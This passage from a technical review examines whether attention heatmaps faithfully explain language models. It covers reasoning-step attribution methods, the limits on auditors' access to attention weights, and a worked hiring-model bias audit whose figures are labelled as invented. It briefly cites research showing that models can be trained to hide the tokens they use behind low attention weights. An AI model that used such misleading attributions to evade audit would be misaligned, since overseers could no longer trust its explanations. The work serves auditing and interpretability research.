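To make the test fair, Huang and Chan raise all of a method's scores to the same power, chosen to bring their average to a fixed target. For example, squaring scores of 0.9 and 0.3 gives 0.81 and 0.09, which lowers the average from 0.60 to 0.45 without changing the order. They repeat the test for targets from 5% to 95%. *ICE* avoids the same problem by keeping 20% of the tokens for every explanation and every random set.

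Grad-ELLM, which came first in the table, is Huang and Chan's own method. It combines attention with gradients. In each layer, token j gets a score of

max(0, λⱼ (g · vⱼ))

where vⱼ is the token's value vector and g is the gradient of the answer's logit with respect to the attention output. λⱼ is a softened attention weight, which comes from rescaling the similarity between query and key to between 0 and 1 instead of applying the softmax. The formula therefore includes the content and direction that a heatmap leaves out. But it replaces negative scores with zero, so it can't show which words count against an answer.

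Under the corrected measures, random scores came last on Soft-NS in both main models tested, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. No method was clearly best. Last-layer attention averaged 0.49 on one model and 0.46 on the other, and the four gradient methods were within about 0.01 of it on both.

Grad-ELLM had the best average on corrected Soft-NC for both models, but this is weak evidence that it is the best method. On one model it led by only 0.520 to 0.517. On the other it led by 0.92 to 0.89, but only because of a single dataset of yes-or-no questions, where all scores were much higher than elsewhere. Without that dataset, Grad-ELLM averaged 0.55 and attention 0.57.

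Random scores also did surprisingly well on corrected Soft-NC, beating attention on one model, by 0.78 to 0.77, and two of the four gradient methods on the other. Huang and Chan note that the attribution methods beat random scores only when the target was above about 50%. They aren't sure whether this is because the models need a lot of context to do the tasks at all or because the methods put the most important words in the wrong order.

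## Which reasoning steps a model uses

A model's use of a reasoning trace is harder to explain than its use of a film review or news article, because the model generates most of the trace itself. A step in the trace can affect the answer directly, when later tokens attend to it, or indirectly, by changing which steps the model generates next. An attention map covers only the text that the model generated, so it can't show how the trace would have continued without that step.

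Some researchers still score reasoning steps by the attention they receive from the answer. *FROST* (2026) sums the attention weights from the final answer's first token to each part of the reasoning trace and treats the total as that part's contribution. *Reasoning Denoiser* (2026) uses the answer's last token in much the same way to detect hallucinations.

### A plan that determines the answer

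Suppose a model has to work out how much Sam owes after borrowing £1,000 for two years at 10% interest a year. The question doesn't say whether the interest compounds. The model writes:

1. "I'll assume the interest compounds."
2. "After one year, Sam owes £1,100."
3. "After two years, Sam owes £1,100 × 1.1 = £1,210."

It then answers £1,210. Suppose also that if the model started again, it would choose compound interest half the time and simple interest, which gives £1,200, the other half. Measurements of the plan and the final calculation might look like this:

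| Sentence | Attention from the answer | Fall in the chance of £1,210 if you hide the sentence in the finished trace | Rise in the chance of £1,210 once the model has written the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan (1) | 0.01 | 0 points | 48 points (50% to 98%) |
| Calculation (3) | 0.70 | 59 points (99% to 40%) | 1 point (98% to 99%) |

The plan gets almost no attention from the answer, and hiding it doesn't change the answer, because the calculation already contains the result. But the answer is £1,210 rather than £1,200 because the model chose compound interest in the plan. Once it had made that choice, it was almost certain to write the calculation from which it copied the answer. An attention heatmap would therefore highlight the calculation rather than the choice that determined the answer.

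Both columns of effects are valid. Hiding a sentence measures its effect with the rest of the text held fixed, while rewriting the trace from that point measures its total effect, including any changes it causes in later steps.

A step may also have no effect of either kind. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Interventional Step Credit* (2026) describes a case in which the model writes out a step, but the answer depends on earlier text rather than on that step.

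### Resampling each sentence

*Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) compared three ways of finding the sentences that matter most in a reasoning trace. The study used R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model, and 10 maths problems that the model solved between 25% and 75% of the time, with one correct and one incorrect trace for each problem. The 20 traces averaged 144 sentences. GPT-4o labelled each sentence by its function, such as planning, calculating, recalling facts or expressing uncertainty.

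The team's resampling measure works as follows:

1. Cut the trace off just before a sentence and have the model finish it 100 times. Each continuation is called a rollout.
2. Do the same from just after the sentence.
3. Compare the two distributions of final answers using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, Σ p(a) log(p(a) / q(a)), where p(a) and q(a) are the probabilities of answer a before and after the sentence. It is 0 if the distributions are identical.

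In the loan example, the plan would score 1.27 and the calculation 0.004.

The model may write the same sentence again, and then the comparison shows little about what the sentence does. So Bogdan and colleagues used a separate model to compare sentences, and kept only the rollouts whose replacement sentence had a clearly different meaning. They call the resulting measure counterfactual importance. Planning sentences and expressions of uncertainty, such as "Wait", scored higher than calculations and recalled facts. The pattern was similar in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

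The team acknowledges that these scores are unreliable when the model almost always writes the same sentence, because few rollouts then survive the filter. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) point out in *Legibility is Not Interpretability* that KL divergence doesn't show whether a step moved the model towards its answer or away from it. It can also be large when probability only moves between irrelevant answers.

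### Receiver heads

Bogdan and colleagues measured each head's attention between two sentences by averaging its weights over all the token pairs between them. A sentence's score for that head is the average attention it gets from later sentences, excluding the ones closest to it.

Some heads concentrate on a few sentences. To find them, the team calculated the kurtosis of each head's scores:

kurtosis = average of (score − mean)⁴ / variance²

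Kurtosis raises each score's distance from the mean to the fourth power, so rare, extreme scores have a lot of influence on it. If a head gives one sentence in ten a score of 1 and the others 0, its kurtosis is 8.1. If it gives five of the ten a score of 1, its kurtosis is only 1. The team calls the heads with the highest kurtosis "receiver heads".

The same heads tended to have high kurtosis on different problems, with a correlation of 0.67 between one half of the problems and the other. The top 16 heads largely attended to the same sentences (average correlation 0.60), although the correlation was also fairly high among randomly chosen heads (0.45). The top 16 attended most to sentences used for planning, expressing uncertainty or checking earlier work, and little to calculations.

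The researchers tested whether receiver heads matter by switching them off. Without the top 512 of the model's 1,920 heads, accuracy on a set of 32 problems fell from 64% to 28%. When they switched off the same number of other heads, matched by layer, accuracy fell to 37%. With 256 heads switched off, accuracy was 49% for receiver heads and 53% for the others, which is too close to show a difference. Receiver heads seem to matter somewhat more than other heads, but this test doesn't show which sentences they get useful information from.

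Kurtosis also has the limitations of the attention weights it is computed from. It ignores value vectors, so a head that puts most of its weight on an attention sink inside the trace could qualify as a receiver head. A sentence's position also affects its score. A later sentence shares attention with more earlier text, which lowers its score, but it is also closer on average to the sentences that attend to it, which raises the score. Bogdan and colleagues found no sign that these biases explain their results, but their only correction was to leave out the nearest neighbours.

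### Suppressing attention to a sentence

The third measure is an intervention. The team blocked every head in every layer from attending to one sentence, kept the rest of the trace as written, and recorded how much the model's predictions changed at each later sentence. This gives a score for every pair of sentences.

In the loan example, suppression would probably show a strong link from the plan to the calculation, because "× 1.1" is less predictable without the plan. It would show another link from the calculation to the answer, but almost no direct link from the plan to the answer. An auditor could find the plan by following the chain of links, but not by looking only at what affects the answer directly.

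Bogdan and colleagues describe these scores as measuring direct effects. The effects are direct in that the words in between stay the same. But blocking a sentence also removes its information from the vectors at the sentences in between, so the scores can include indirect effects through those vectors.

To compare suppression with resampling, the team also used the rollouts to measure how much each sentence changes the probability that a later one appears. For example, in a problem about page numbers, a plan to count the 4s in the units place raised the probability of a later sentence that starts the count by 39 percentage points. The average rank correlations between the measures were:

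| Measures compared | Correlation | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Receiver-head attention and resampling | 0.22 | 0.17 to 0.30 |
| Suppression and resampling | 0.20 | 0.12 to 0.27 |
| Suppression and resampling, sentences fewer than five apart | 0.34 | 0.27 to 0.40 |
| Receiver-head attention and suppression | 0.19 | 0.10 to 0.28 |

Attention's correlation with resampling was only 0.22, but suppression, which is a causal measure, did no better. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because attention was scored per sentence and suppression per pair of sentences. Still, a low correlation with resampling is clearly not enough to reject a measure. Resampling lets the model write different later steps, while attention and suppression both concern the steps it actually wrote. This difference may explain the low correlations. It fits with the higher correlation for nearby sentences,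 which have less text between them for an effect to pass through. Random variation between rollouts also lowers any correlation with resampling.

The correlation of 0.19 between attention and suppression is harder to dismiss, because both measures hold the text fixed. It suggests that receiver-head attention is a weak guide even to which sentences the later text depends on. But suppression is also an imperfect standard, because it puts the model in a state it never encountered in training. Bogdan and colleagues argue that receiver-head scores may still be useful because they take little compute and need no extra runs of the model. A better choice of heads might also help, since AT2, which learns from ablations how much to rely on each head, beat averaged attention on reasoning traces.

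### Why calculations look important on some measures

Earlier researchers often measured a step's importance by interrupting the model and forcing it to answer immediately. With this method, Bogdan and colleagues forced 100 answers after each sentence and compared the distribution of answers before and after it. By this measure, calculations had the largest effect of any sentence type.

The loan example shows how that can happen. If you force an answer just before the final calculation, the model has to multiply without writing out the steps and may make a mistake, whereas just after the calculation it only has to copy the result. With resampling, the model can continue the trace, so it does the calculation either way and the difference largely disappears.

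Forced answers can also miss an important plan, because the model hasn't yet carried it out. In one trace, the model was asked how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It first multiplied five digits by four bits and got 20. The right answer is 19, because the leading 6 is 110 in binary, not 0110. In sentence 13, the model suggested converting the number to decimal instead, and the share of rollouts that reached the right answer rose sharply. Forced answers did not show that this sentence mattered. The receiver heads did better in this trace, since they tended to pick out sentences that began a calculation or stated a key conclusion.

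It isn't clear that calculations are unimportant in general, even by resampling. Du and colleagues ran 50 rollouts from each step of traces by small Qwen models. They define a step's importance as its advantage:

advantage = P(original answer, given the step) − P(original answer, before the step)

A step counts as consequential if, with at least 95% confidence, its advantage is above 0.1 or below −0.1. When the 1.7-billion-parameter model used its thinking mode and got the answer right, calculations and expressions of uncertainty were among the types of step most often consequential. A smaller model may make more mistakes in its calculations, which would make a correct one less certain in advance. The two studies also divide traces into steps differently, so we can't determine the reason by comparing them.

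A step can be logically necessary and still have an advantage of zero. Du and colleagues give the example of a model evaluating a logical expression that it would get right from any point in the trace. Advantage measures whether a step changes the likely outcome, and this one doesn't, so they don't consider the zero score a flaw. An auditor who wants to know whether the answer depends on a stated fact needs a different test, either holding the later text fixed or changing the fact itself.

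### AttriCoT

Resampling takes a lot of computation. With 100 rollouts per sentence, a trace of average length in *Thought Anchors* needs over 14,000 of them. Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, propose a cheaper method called AttriCoT, which keeps the trace as written and measures how each step depends on the text before it. It uses a linear model:

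log P(step t) ≈ γₜ + Σᵢ βᵢₜ zᵢ

Here zᵢ is 1 if an earlier piece of text i is present and 0 if it isn't, γₜ is a constant, and βᵢₜ is the importance of piece i for step t. The pieces include parts of the question as well as earlier steps. The method deletes each piece in turn, runs the model once on what remains, and records the log-probability of every later step, averaged over its tokens. If deleting step 3 lowers the average log-probability of step 7 from −0.2 to −0.9, step 3 has an importance of 0.7 for step 7. A question with 5 sentences and a trace with 100 steps would need 105 runs.

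The team tested AttriCoT on traces from four reasoning models with 8 to 14 billion parameters, using five datasets of maths, science, general knowledge and logic problems. For each step, they deleted the earlier pieces that a method ranked highest, up to 20% of them, and measured how far the step's log-probability fell. A higher score means that the method found pieces whose removal had a larger effect. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the scores were:

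| Method | DS-Llama-8B | DS-Qwen-14B | DS-Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttriCoT | 231 | 217 | 139 | 167 |
| Deletion scored by KL divergence | 196 | 182 | 123 | 161 |
| GPT-OSS-120B ranking the text, with an example | 136 | 143 | 62 | 72 |
| Attention weights zeroed in one layer | 107 | 87 | 66 | 58 |

The second row shows the better of two versions of the *Thought Anchors* masking method. That method can mask a piece by blocking attention to it or by deleting it from the text, and Wei and colleagues used deletion. The gap between 231 and 196 doesn't show that deleting text works better than suppressing attention, because both methods delete the same pieces and differ in how they score the effect. AttriCoT also has a built-in advantage, because it is fitted to changes in log-probability after deletions, which the test also measures. AttriCoT usually led, but on logic puzzles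 with Qwen3-8B the KL version was slightly ahead, by 292.4 to 291.7.

The method in the last row sets the attention weights on a step to zero in every head of a single layer, rescales the remaining weights to sum to 1, and sends the result almost straight to the model's output, skipping all later layers. It leaves the vectors at later steps unchanged, although these may already contain information from the step it is supposed to remove. Wei and colleagues tried five layers in each model and reported the best. The method's low score shows that intervening on attention in one layer is a poor substitute for deleting the text. The score doesn't measure how well the raw attention weights shown in heatmaps would rank the steps, or how well blocking attention in every layer would work.

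AttriCoT holds the text fixed, so in the loan example it should give the plan a high score for the calculation and a score near zero for the answer. Like other leave-one-out methods, it can miss steps that duplicate each other. A version that also deletes random pairs of pieces addresses this in principle, but it raised the DS-Llama-8B score only from 231.0 to 232.4.

### Repeated and redundant steps

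Reasoning models often restate their results, which makes attention from the answer even harder to interpret. According to *Reasoning Denoiser*, attention tends to concentrate on the last occurrence of repeated content. If the loan trace ended with "So Sam owes £1,210", that sentence could receive most of the weight instead of the calculation that produced the figure. The paper's method uses this pattern to filter out repetition, but an auditor could easily mistake the restatement for the source. *Reasoning Denoiser* also warns that scores for individual traces vary with their length and structure, even though attention is informative when averaged over many examples.

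Many late reasoning steps may have no effect on the answer. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) measured the probability of the final answer after each step in several families of reasoning models. The models typically switched from changeable guesses to a stable answer well before the trace ended, often in a single step. Later steps left the answer's probability unchanged, and shortening traces by up to 55% caused little loss of performance. A late restatement could therefore be the brightest part of an attention heatmap even though the answer was settled before it.

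Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*, looked for the smallest set of steps that still leads to the right answer. They used gradients to trace which steps influenced the answer, directly or through other steps, then removed steps one at a time for as long as the model still answered correctly. Across five models and two maths datasets, the remaining steps made up 18% to 31% of the part of the trace needed to reach the answer. Removing steps in random order left 22% to 33%, and did slightly better than using gradients in one of the ten comparisons. Most steps could therefore be removed, but using gradients helped only a little compared with removing steps in random order.

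Reading the trace doesn't reliably reveal the important steps either. When the same team asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to sort steps into important and removable ones, it was right at most 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Du and colleagues describe two steps in a geometry problem that both begin with "Alternatively" and suggest checking for a mistake. One made no difference, while the other raised the probability of the final answer from 52% to 94%.

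Two interventions on the same step can give different results. *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (2026) changed stated facts in reasoning traces, either by editing the text or by patching the model's internal vectors at one layer. Editing changed the answer as predicted in 88% of 873 cases, about 11 percentage points more often than patching did. One likely reason is that an edit changes everything the model computes from that text, while a patch at one layer can miss information that has already moved elsewhere. *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (2025) accounts for redundant steps by measuring a step's effect twice, once with the earlier steps intact and once with small changes to their numbers. A step that repeats an earlier result might affect the answer only in the second case.

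Attention can also mislead about which models rely on their reasoning steps. In *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) compared models' attention to real reasoning traces with their attention to the same traces after shuffling the sentences. Shuffling made no difference to Qwen3-0.6B's attention on school maths problems, and they concluded that the model attends to positions and not to content. Yet they report that removing a single sentence changed its answer 55% of the time. The larger Qwen3-8B's attention changed more with shuffling, even where its steps seemed to make little difference to the answer. The evidence is thin, with 50 examples per task. A shuffled trace also contains the same sentences as the original, so a model could attend to the same content in both and the test would show no difference.

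Attention patterns are stronger evidence when researchers also test them by intervening on the model. *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* (2026) examined a small model that learned to count items by writing a trace. In the attention map, one head attended from each new entry in the trace to the separator just before it, a kind of token that can store information about earlier text. Setting this head's output to zero at those positions showed that the head mattered, because the share of exactly correct traces fell from 87% to 39%. Every output still had a valid format.

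## What an audit can conclude from attention

Attention weights can show an auditor which tokens a model's attention heads read from and suggest which ones to test. They can't show that the model didn't use a piece of information. Outside auditors often can't get a closed model's attention weights, and even the company that runs the model may not have stored them.

### Access to attention weights

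*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that external evaluators often get only black-box access. They can send prompts and read the outputs, sometimes including the reasoning trace, but they can't see the model's activations, gradients or parameters. Their time can also be short. Two outside groups had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5.

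The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access but doesn't explain what that means in practice, so Charnock and colleagues propose three levels. Black-box access is the lowest, grey-box access adds some internal information, such as log-probabilities or activations, and white-box access adds gradients and the ability to fine-tune. An auditor who wants attention weights would need more than black-box access.

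Storing the weights also takes a lot of memory. The basic way to compute attention builds each head's full table of weights. For a text of 100,000 tokens, one head's table has 10 billion entries, which take up 20 gigabytes at two bytes each. A faster method, FlashAttention, works through the earlier tokens in blocks. It adds each block's contribution to the head's output, keeps a running total for the softmax and discards the block's scores. The output is the same, but no table of weights remains. According to *OrigaMI* (Blum, Silberstein and David, 2026), this kind of code is the default in vLLM and SGLang, two programs that companies use to run language models.

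Anyone with access to the model can recover the weights in several ways. Hugging Face's *Attention backends*, a guide to a widely used software library, explains how to switch from the faster methods to the basic one, which uses much more memory. *Your Model Already Knows* (2026), on models that control robots, saves the vectors entering each attention layer and recomputes the weights for a single head. Blum and colleagues modified FlashAttention to export every weight above a chosen threshold, with little overhead.

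Logging only the weights above a threshold works well for finding high weights, but it can leave out low weights that add up to most of a head's attention. If the threshold is 0.01, a head could give 0.009 to each of 100 tokens, and 90% of its attention would be missing from the log.

### Studying an open model instead

An outsider who can't see inside a closed model may study an open one and hope that the findings carry over. Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Fidelity*, tested this idea at Meta with eleven models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families. Their main test used BoolQ, a set of true-or-false questions about short passages. The team split 3,270 prompts into 27,516 segments, roughly one per sentence, including the instructions and the question. It took two measurements for each segment:

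- **Attention** is the total weight that the final position gives to the segment's tokens, averaged over all heads and layers.
- **The ablation effect** is the log-odds of "true" over "false" for the full prompt, minus the log-odds after deleting the segment.

The team compared models using r², the squared correlation, which is the share of the variation in one set of numbers that a straight-line fit to the other explains. For the five open models whose attention the team could read, the medians across pairs were:

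| Comparison | Median r² |
|---|---|
| Attention in two models | 0.904 |
| Log-odds of the answer in two models | 0.650 |
| Ablation effects in two models | 0.399 |
| One model's attention and another's ablation effects | 0.005 |

Two models can have very similar attention maps even when their answers depend on different sentences. The smallest model, Qwen 2.5 0.5B, attended to nearly the same segments as the larger ones, although its answers agreed poorly with theirs.

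Some of the agreement in attention probably has little to do with the passages. Every prompt begins with the same instructions. If the first token is an attention sink in all five models, the first segment gets a large share of the weight in every prompt, which would raise r² whatever the models did with the rest of the text.

The figure of 0.005 makes attention look worse than it is, because attention weights are never negative, while ablation effects can be. Suppose four sentences have attention weights of 0.4, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1, and effects of +4, −4, +1 and −1. The weights are exactly proportional to the sizes of the effects, yet r² is 0. The problem is especially serious in this test because a positive effect means support for "true" rather than for the model's answer, so when a model correctly answers "false", the sentence that led to that answer has a negative effect.

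Chlenski and colleagues repeated the comparison using the size of the effects without their signs, this time using the open models' attention to predict effects in all eleven models. Attention explained 20% of the variation, compared with 0.2% with the signs included. Part of the 20% came from the question, which had the highest attention and the largest effect. Among passage sentences alone, attention explained 14%, or 11% after adjusting for sentence length. The distance that deleting a sentence moved the open model's own final vector was a better predictor, explaining 42.5%.

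These figures compare one model's attention with another model's ablation effects, and a model's attention might predict its own effects better. The correlations in the table limit how much better. Let a be the correlation between two models' attention, and b the correlation between the first model's attention and the second model's effects. The correlation between the second model's attention and its own effects can't be higher than

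ab + √((1 − a²)(1 − b²))

The medians give a = 0.95 and b = 0.07, so the limit is about 0.38 (r² = 0.14). In a typical pair, averaged attention would therefore explain at most about 14% of the variation in the same model's signed effects. This limit is rough because the two medians may come from different pairs. It doesn't apply to the unsigned comparison or to better ways of combining heads, such as AT2.

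An open model's ablation effects are a better guide to a closed model than the open model's attention. One test used Qwen 2.5 14B to predict which passage sentence had the largest effect on GPT-4o's answer. In the third of prompts where Qwen's answer depended most on a single sentence, the prediction was right 82% of the time, compared with 29% by chance and 63% for picking the sentence that shared the most words with the question. In the other prompts, it was right 47% of the time.

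The method was much less reliable for the cases that auditors often care about most. When a closed model gave a wrong answer and Qwen gave the right one, the two models had the same top sentence only 40% to 49% of the time, even in the favourable third of prompts.

An auditor may not need an open model. If a closed model returns log-probabilities, the auditor can delete parts of its prompts and measure the effects directly, as the team did with GPT-4o. The team excluded the Claude and GPT-5 families because they don't return log-probabilities. An auditor could still test such models by editing the prompt, running each version many times and counting how often each answer appears.

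### Claims that attention can support

Attention weights show where a head read. If a head in layer 20 gave a full stop a weight of 0.6, that is a fact about the calculation. The auditor makes a claim about the model's reasons only when they add that the full stop affected the answer.

Attention weights can also help an auditor decide which tokens to test by deletion. A CV of 1,000 tokens has 1,000 single tokens to delete and almost 500,000 pairs. Testing only the 20 tokens with the most attention reduces this to 20 single tokens and 190 pairs. This list will miss some influential tokens, so the auditor should add the tokens the audit is about, however little attention they get.

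A low attention weight on a token doesn't show that the model ignored it, because the model may read the same information from another position. Developers can also train a model to give low weights to tokens it still uses, as Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues showed in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations* (2019).

According to Pruthi and colleagues, De-Arteaga's team (2019) used the attention weights on words such as "she" and "he" to verify gender bias in models that predict people's occupations from their biographies. High attention to these words is a good reason to suspect that a model uses gender, but removing the words is a more direct test. When Pruthi's team built models to tell surgeons from other physicians, accuracy was 96.4% with gendered pronouns and 93.8% without them. The team had made gender more informative by leaving out most of the female surgeons and male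 physicians, so these figures don't show how much gender would matter in ordinary data.

### Auditing a hiring model

Suppose an employer uses a language model that reads CVs and answers "interview" or "reject". An auditor has full access to the model and wants to know whether it uses applicants' postcodes. The auditor has 200 CVs from a richer part of one city. The figures in this example are invented.

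The auditor first has to decide what "uses the postcode" means. It could mean that the model would respond differently if the applicant lived in a poorer area, or if the CV had no postcode. These two counterfactual questions can have different answers. The auditor focuses on the first, because it is closer to the worry about discrimination, and measures how much replacing the postcode changes the log-odds of "interview" over "reject". The replacement postcodes have the same number of tokens as the originals and come from the same city, so they don't obviously contradict the rest of the address.

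The auditor then uses attention to choose positions to test. The final position gives the postcode an average weight of only 0.002, so a heatmap would suggest that the model did not use it. The final position gives more weight to the full stop after the postcode and to the line break that follows. In early layers, heads at both positions attend to the postcode, so either could be a summary token.

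To check for sinks, the auditor replaces the value vectors at each of the two positions with those from a poorer-area version of the same CV. Replacing them at the line break changes nothing, so it is probably a sink. Doing so at the full stop lowers the log-odds, so the auditor lists the full stop for further tests. The auditor also lists the postcode, despite its low weight.

Next, the auditor edits the text of all 200 CVs and lets the model run normally:

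| Edit | Average change in log-odds | Decisions changed |
|---|---|---|
| Swap in a postcode from a poorer area | −0.60 | 31 |
| Swap in another postcode from the same area | −0.02 | 2 |
| Delete the postcode | −0.10 | 6 |
| Delete random text of the same length | −0.12 | 7 |

The first two rows show that the area matters and that the model isn't just reacting to any change of postcode. An auditor who had only deleted the postcode would probably have missed this, because deleting it had no more effect than deleting random text. This may be because the model treats a CV without a postcode much like one from a richer area.

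Comparing the postcode with random text from the CV shows whether the postcode matters more than an average passage of the same length. It doesn't show whether the postcode matters at all, because the random text sometimes includes a qualification that should affect the decision. For a feature the model shouldn't use, such as the postcode, a better baseline is to swap it for another from the same area.

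An outside auditor with black-box access could make the same edits, but might need many more runs. For an applicant whose log-odds of an interview fall from 0.4 to −0.2, the chance falls from 60% to 45%. If the model returns only a randomly sampled decision, the auditor needs about 170 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. If the model writes a reasoning trace first, it should write a new one in every run, because reusing the old trace would hide any effect of the postcode on the reasoning.

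Finally, the auditor traces how the postcode affected the decision, using the frozen-attention test that Tigges and colleagues ran on commas. The replacement value vectors come from the poorer-area version of each CV.

| Value vectors replaced | Average change in log-odds |
|---|---|
| Postcode only | −0.06 |
| Full stop only | −0.34 |
| Postcode and full stop | −0.41 |
| Postcode, full stop and the next ten tokens | −0.52 |

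Most of the effect passed through the full stop, which explains why the heatmap showed so little attention to the postcode. The missing 0.08 could have passed through later positions or through changes in where the heads attended, which freezing the attention weights prevents.

Patching helps the auditor assess proposed fixes, though it doesn't change the verdict, because the text edits had already shown that the model uses the postcode. If the employer offered to stop the final position from attending to the postcode, the auditor could predict from the patching results that this would remove very little of the postcode's effect.

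The auditor's report should stay close to what the tests covered. For example, it could state that in this version of the model, with this prompt and these 200 CVs, moving an applicant to a poorer area lowered the log-odds of an interview by 0.60 on average and changed 31 decisions. It should also give the spread of the effects, because an average near zero can hide large effects in opposite directions.

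If the swaps had made little difference, the auditor could report an upper limit on their average effect, but not that the model ignores where people live. The model might still infer the area from a street name or a school. To test that, the auditor would need to change all the clues to the applicant's area together.

### Models trained to give accurate attributions

Some researchers want to train models whose attributions are accurate from the start. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, set two conditions for a faithful attribution. The first, agreement, is that the attribution predicts the effect of an intervention before anyone carries it out:

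|Δℓ − Δℓ̂| ≤ ξ

Here Δℓ is the actual change in the answer's logit, Δℓ̂ is the change the attribution predicts, and ξ is the largest acceptable error. If the attribution predicts that hiding a postcode will lower the logit by 0.50 and the logit actually falls by 0.42, the error is 0.08. The second condition, validity, is that training prepared the model for the kind of altered input the intervention produces. Deleting words from an ordinary model's prompt can violate this condition.

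Guide Labs built Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, to meet these conditions. During training, Guide Labs replaced random tokens with a mask token and had the model predict the originals. An auditor can therefore replace a postcode with the mask token without giving the model an unfamiliar kind of input.

Steerling-8B also has a layer of concepts just before its output. The team used a library of more than 33,000 labelled concepts and let the model learn others without labels. Each logit is the sum of the concepts' contributions and a remainder. For example, if "education" contributes 1.2 to the logit for "interview", "location" contributes −0.6 and the remainder is 0.1, the logit is 0.7. Removing "location" at this layer raises the logit to 1.3, an increase of exactly the amount the concept had subtracted.

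That guarantee covers only the last step of the calculation, from concepts to logits. It doesn't show which words in the CV activated "location", or whether "education" also contains information about the applicant's area. Madsen's team calls the second problem concept leakage and used extra training objectives to reduce it, but a concept's label can be incomplete even when its numerical contribution is exact.

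The evidence for attributions to input tokens is weaker. Madsen and colleagues calculate these with integrated gradients, using the mask token as the baseline. A token's score can differ from the effect of masking that token alone. In the earlier film review with two decisive phrases, for example, each phrase got a score of 0.5 but removing either one had no effect, which is an error of 0.5 by the team's definition of agreement.

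The path from the baseline also passes through blends of the mask token and the real token. The training the researchers describe used either the mask or the real token, never a blend, although they call these blends states the model was trained on. Their four interpretability metrics all concern the concepts, so none of the metrics measures how well the token scores predict the effects of masking.

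An auditor of Steerling-8B could avoid these problems by masking the postcode and directly measuring how the output changes. This would show only the effect of a missing postcode, so the auditor would still have to swap in other postcodes to find out whether the area matters.

Building in these features didn't make Steerling-8B much less capable. Its average benchmark score was within about 10% of the scores of similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much compute.
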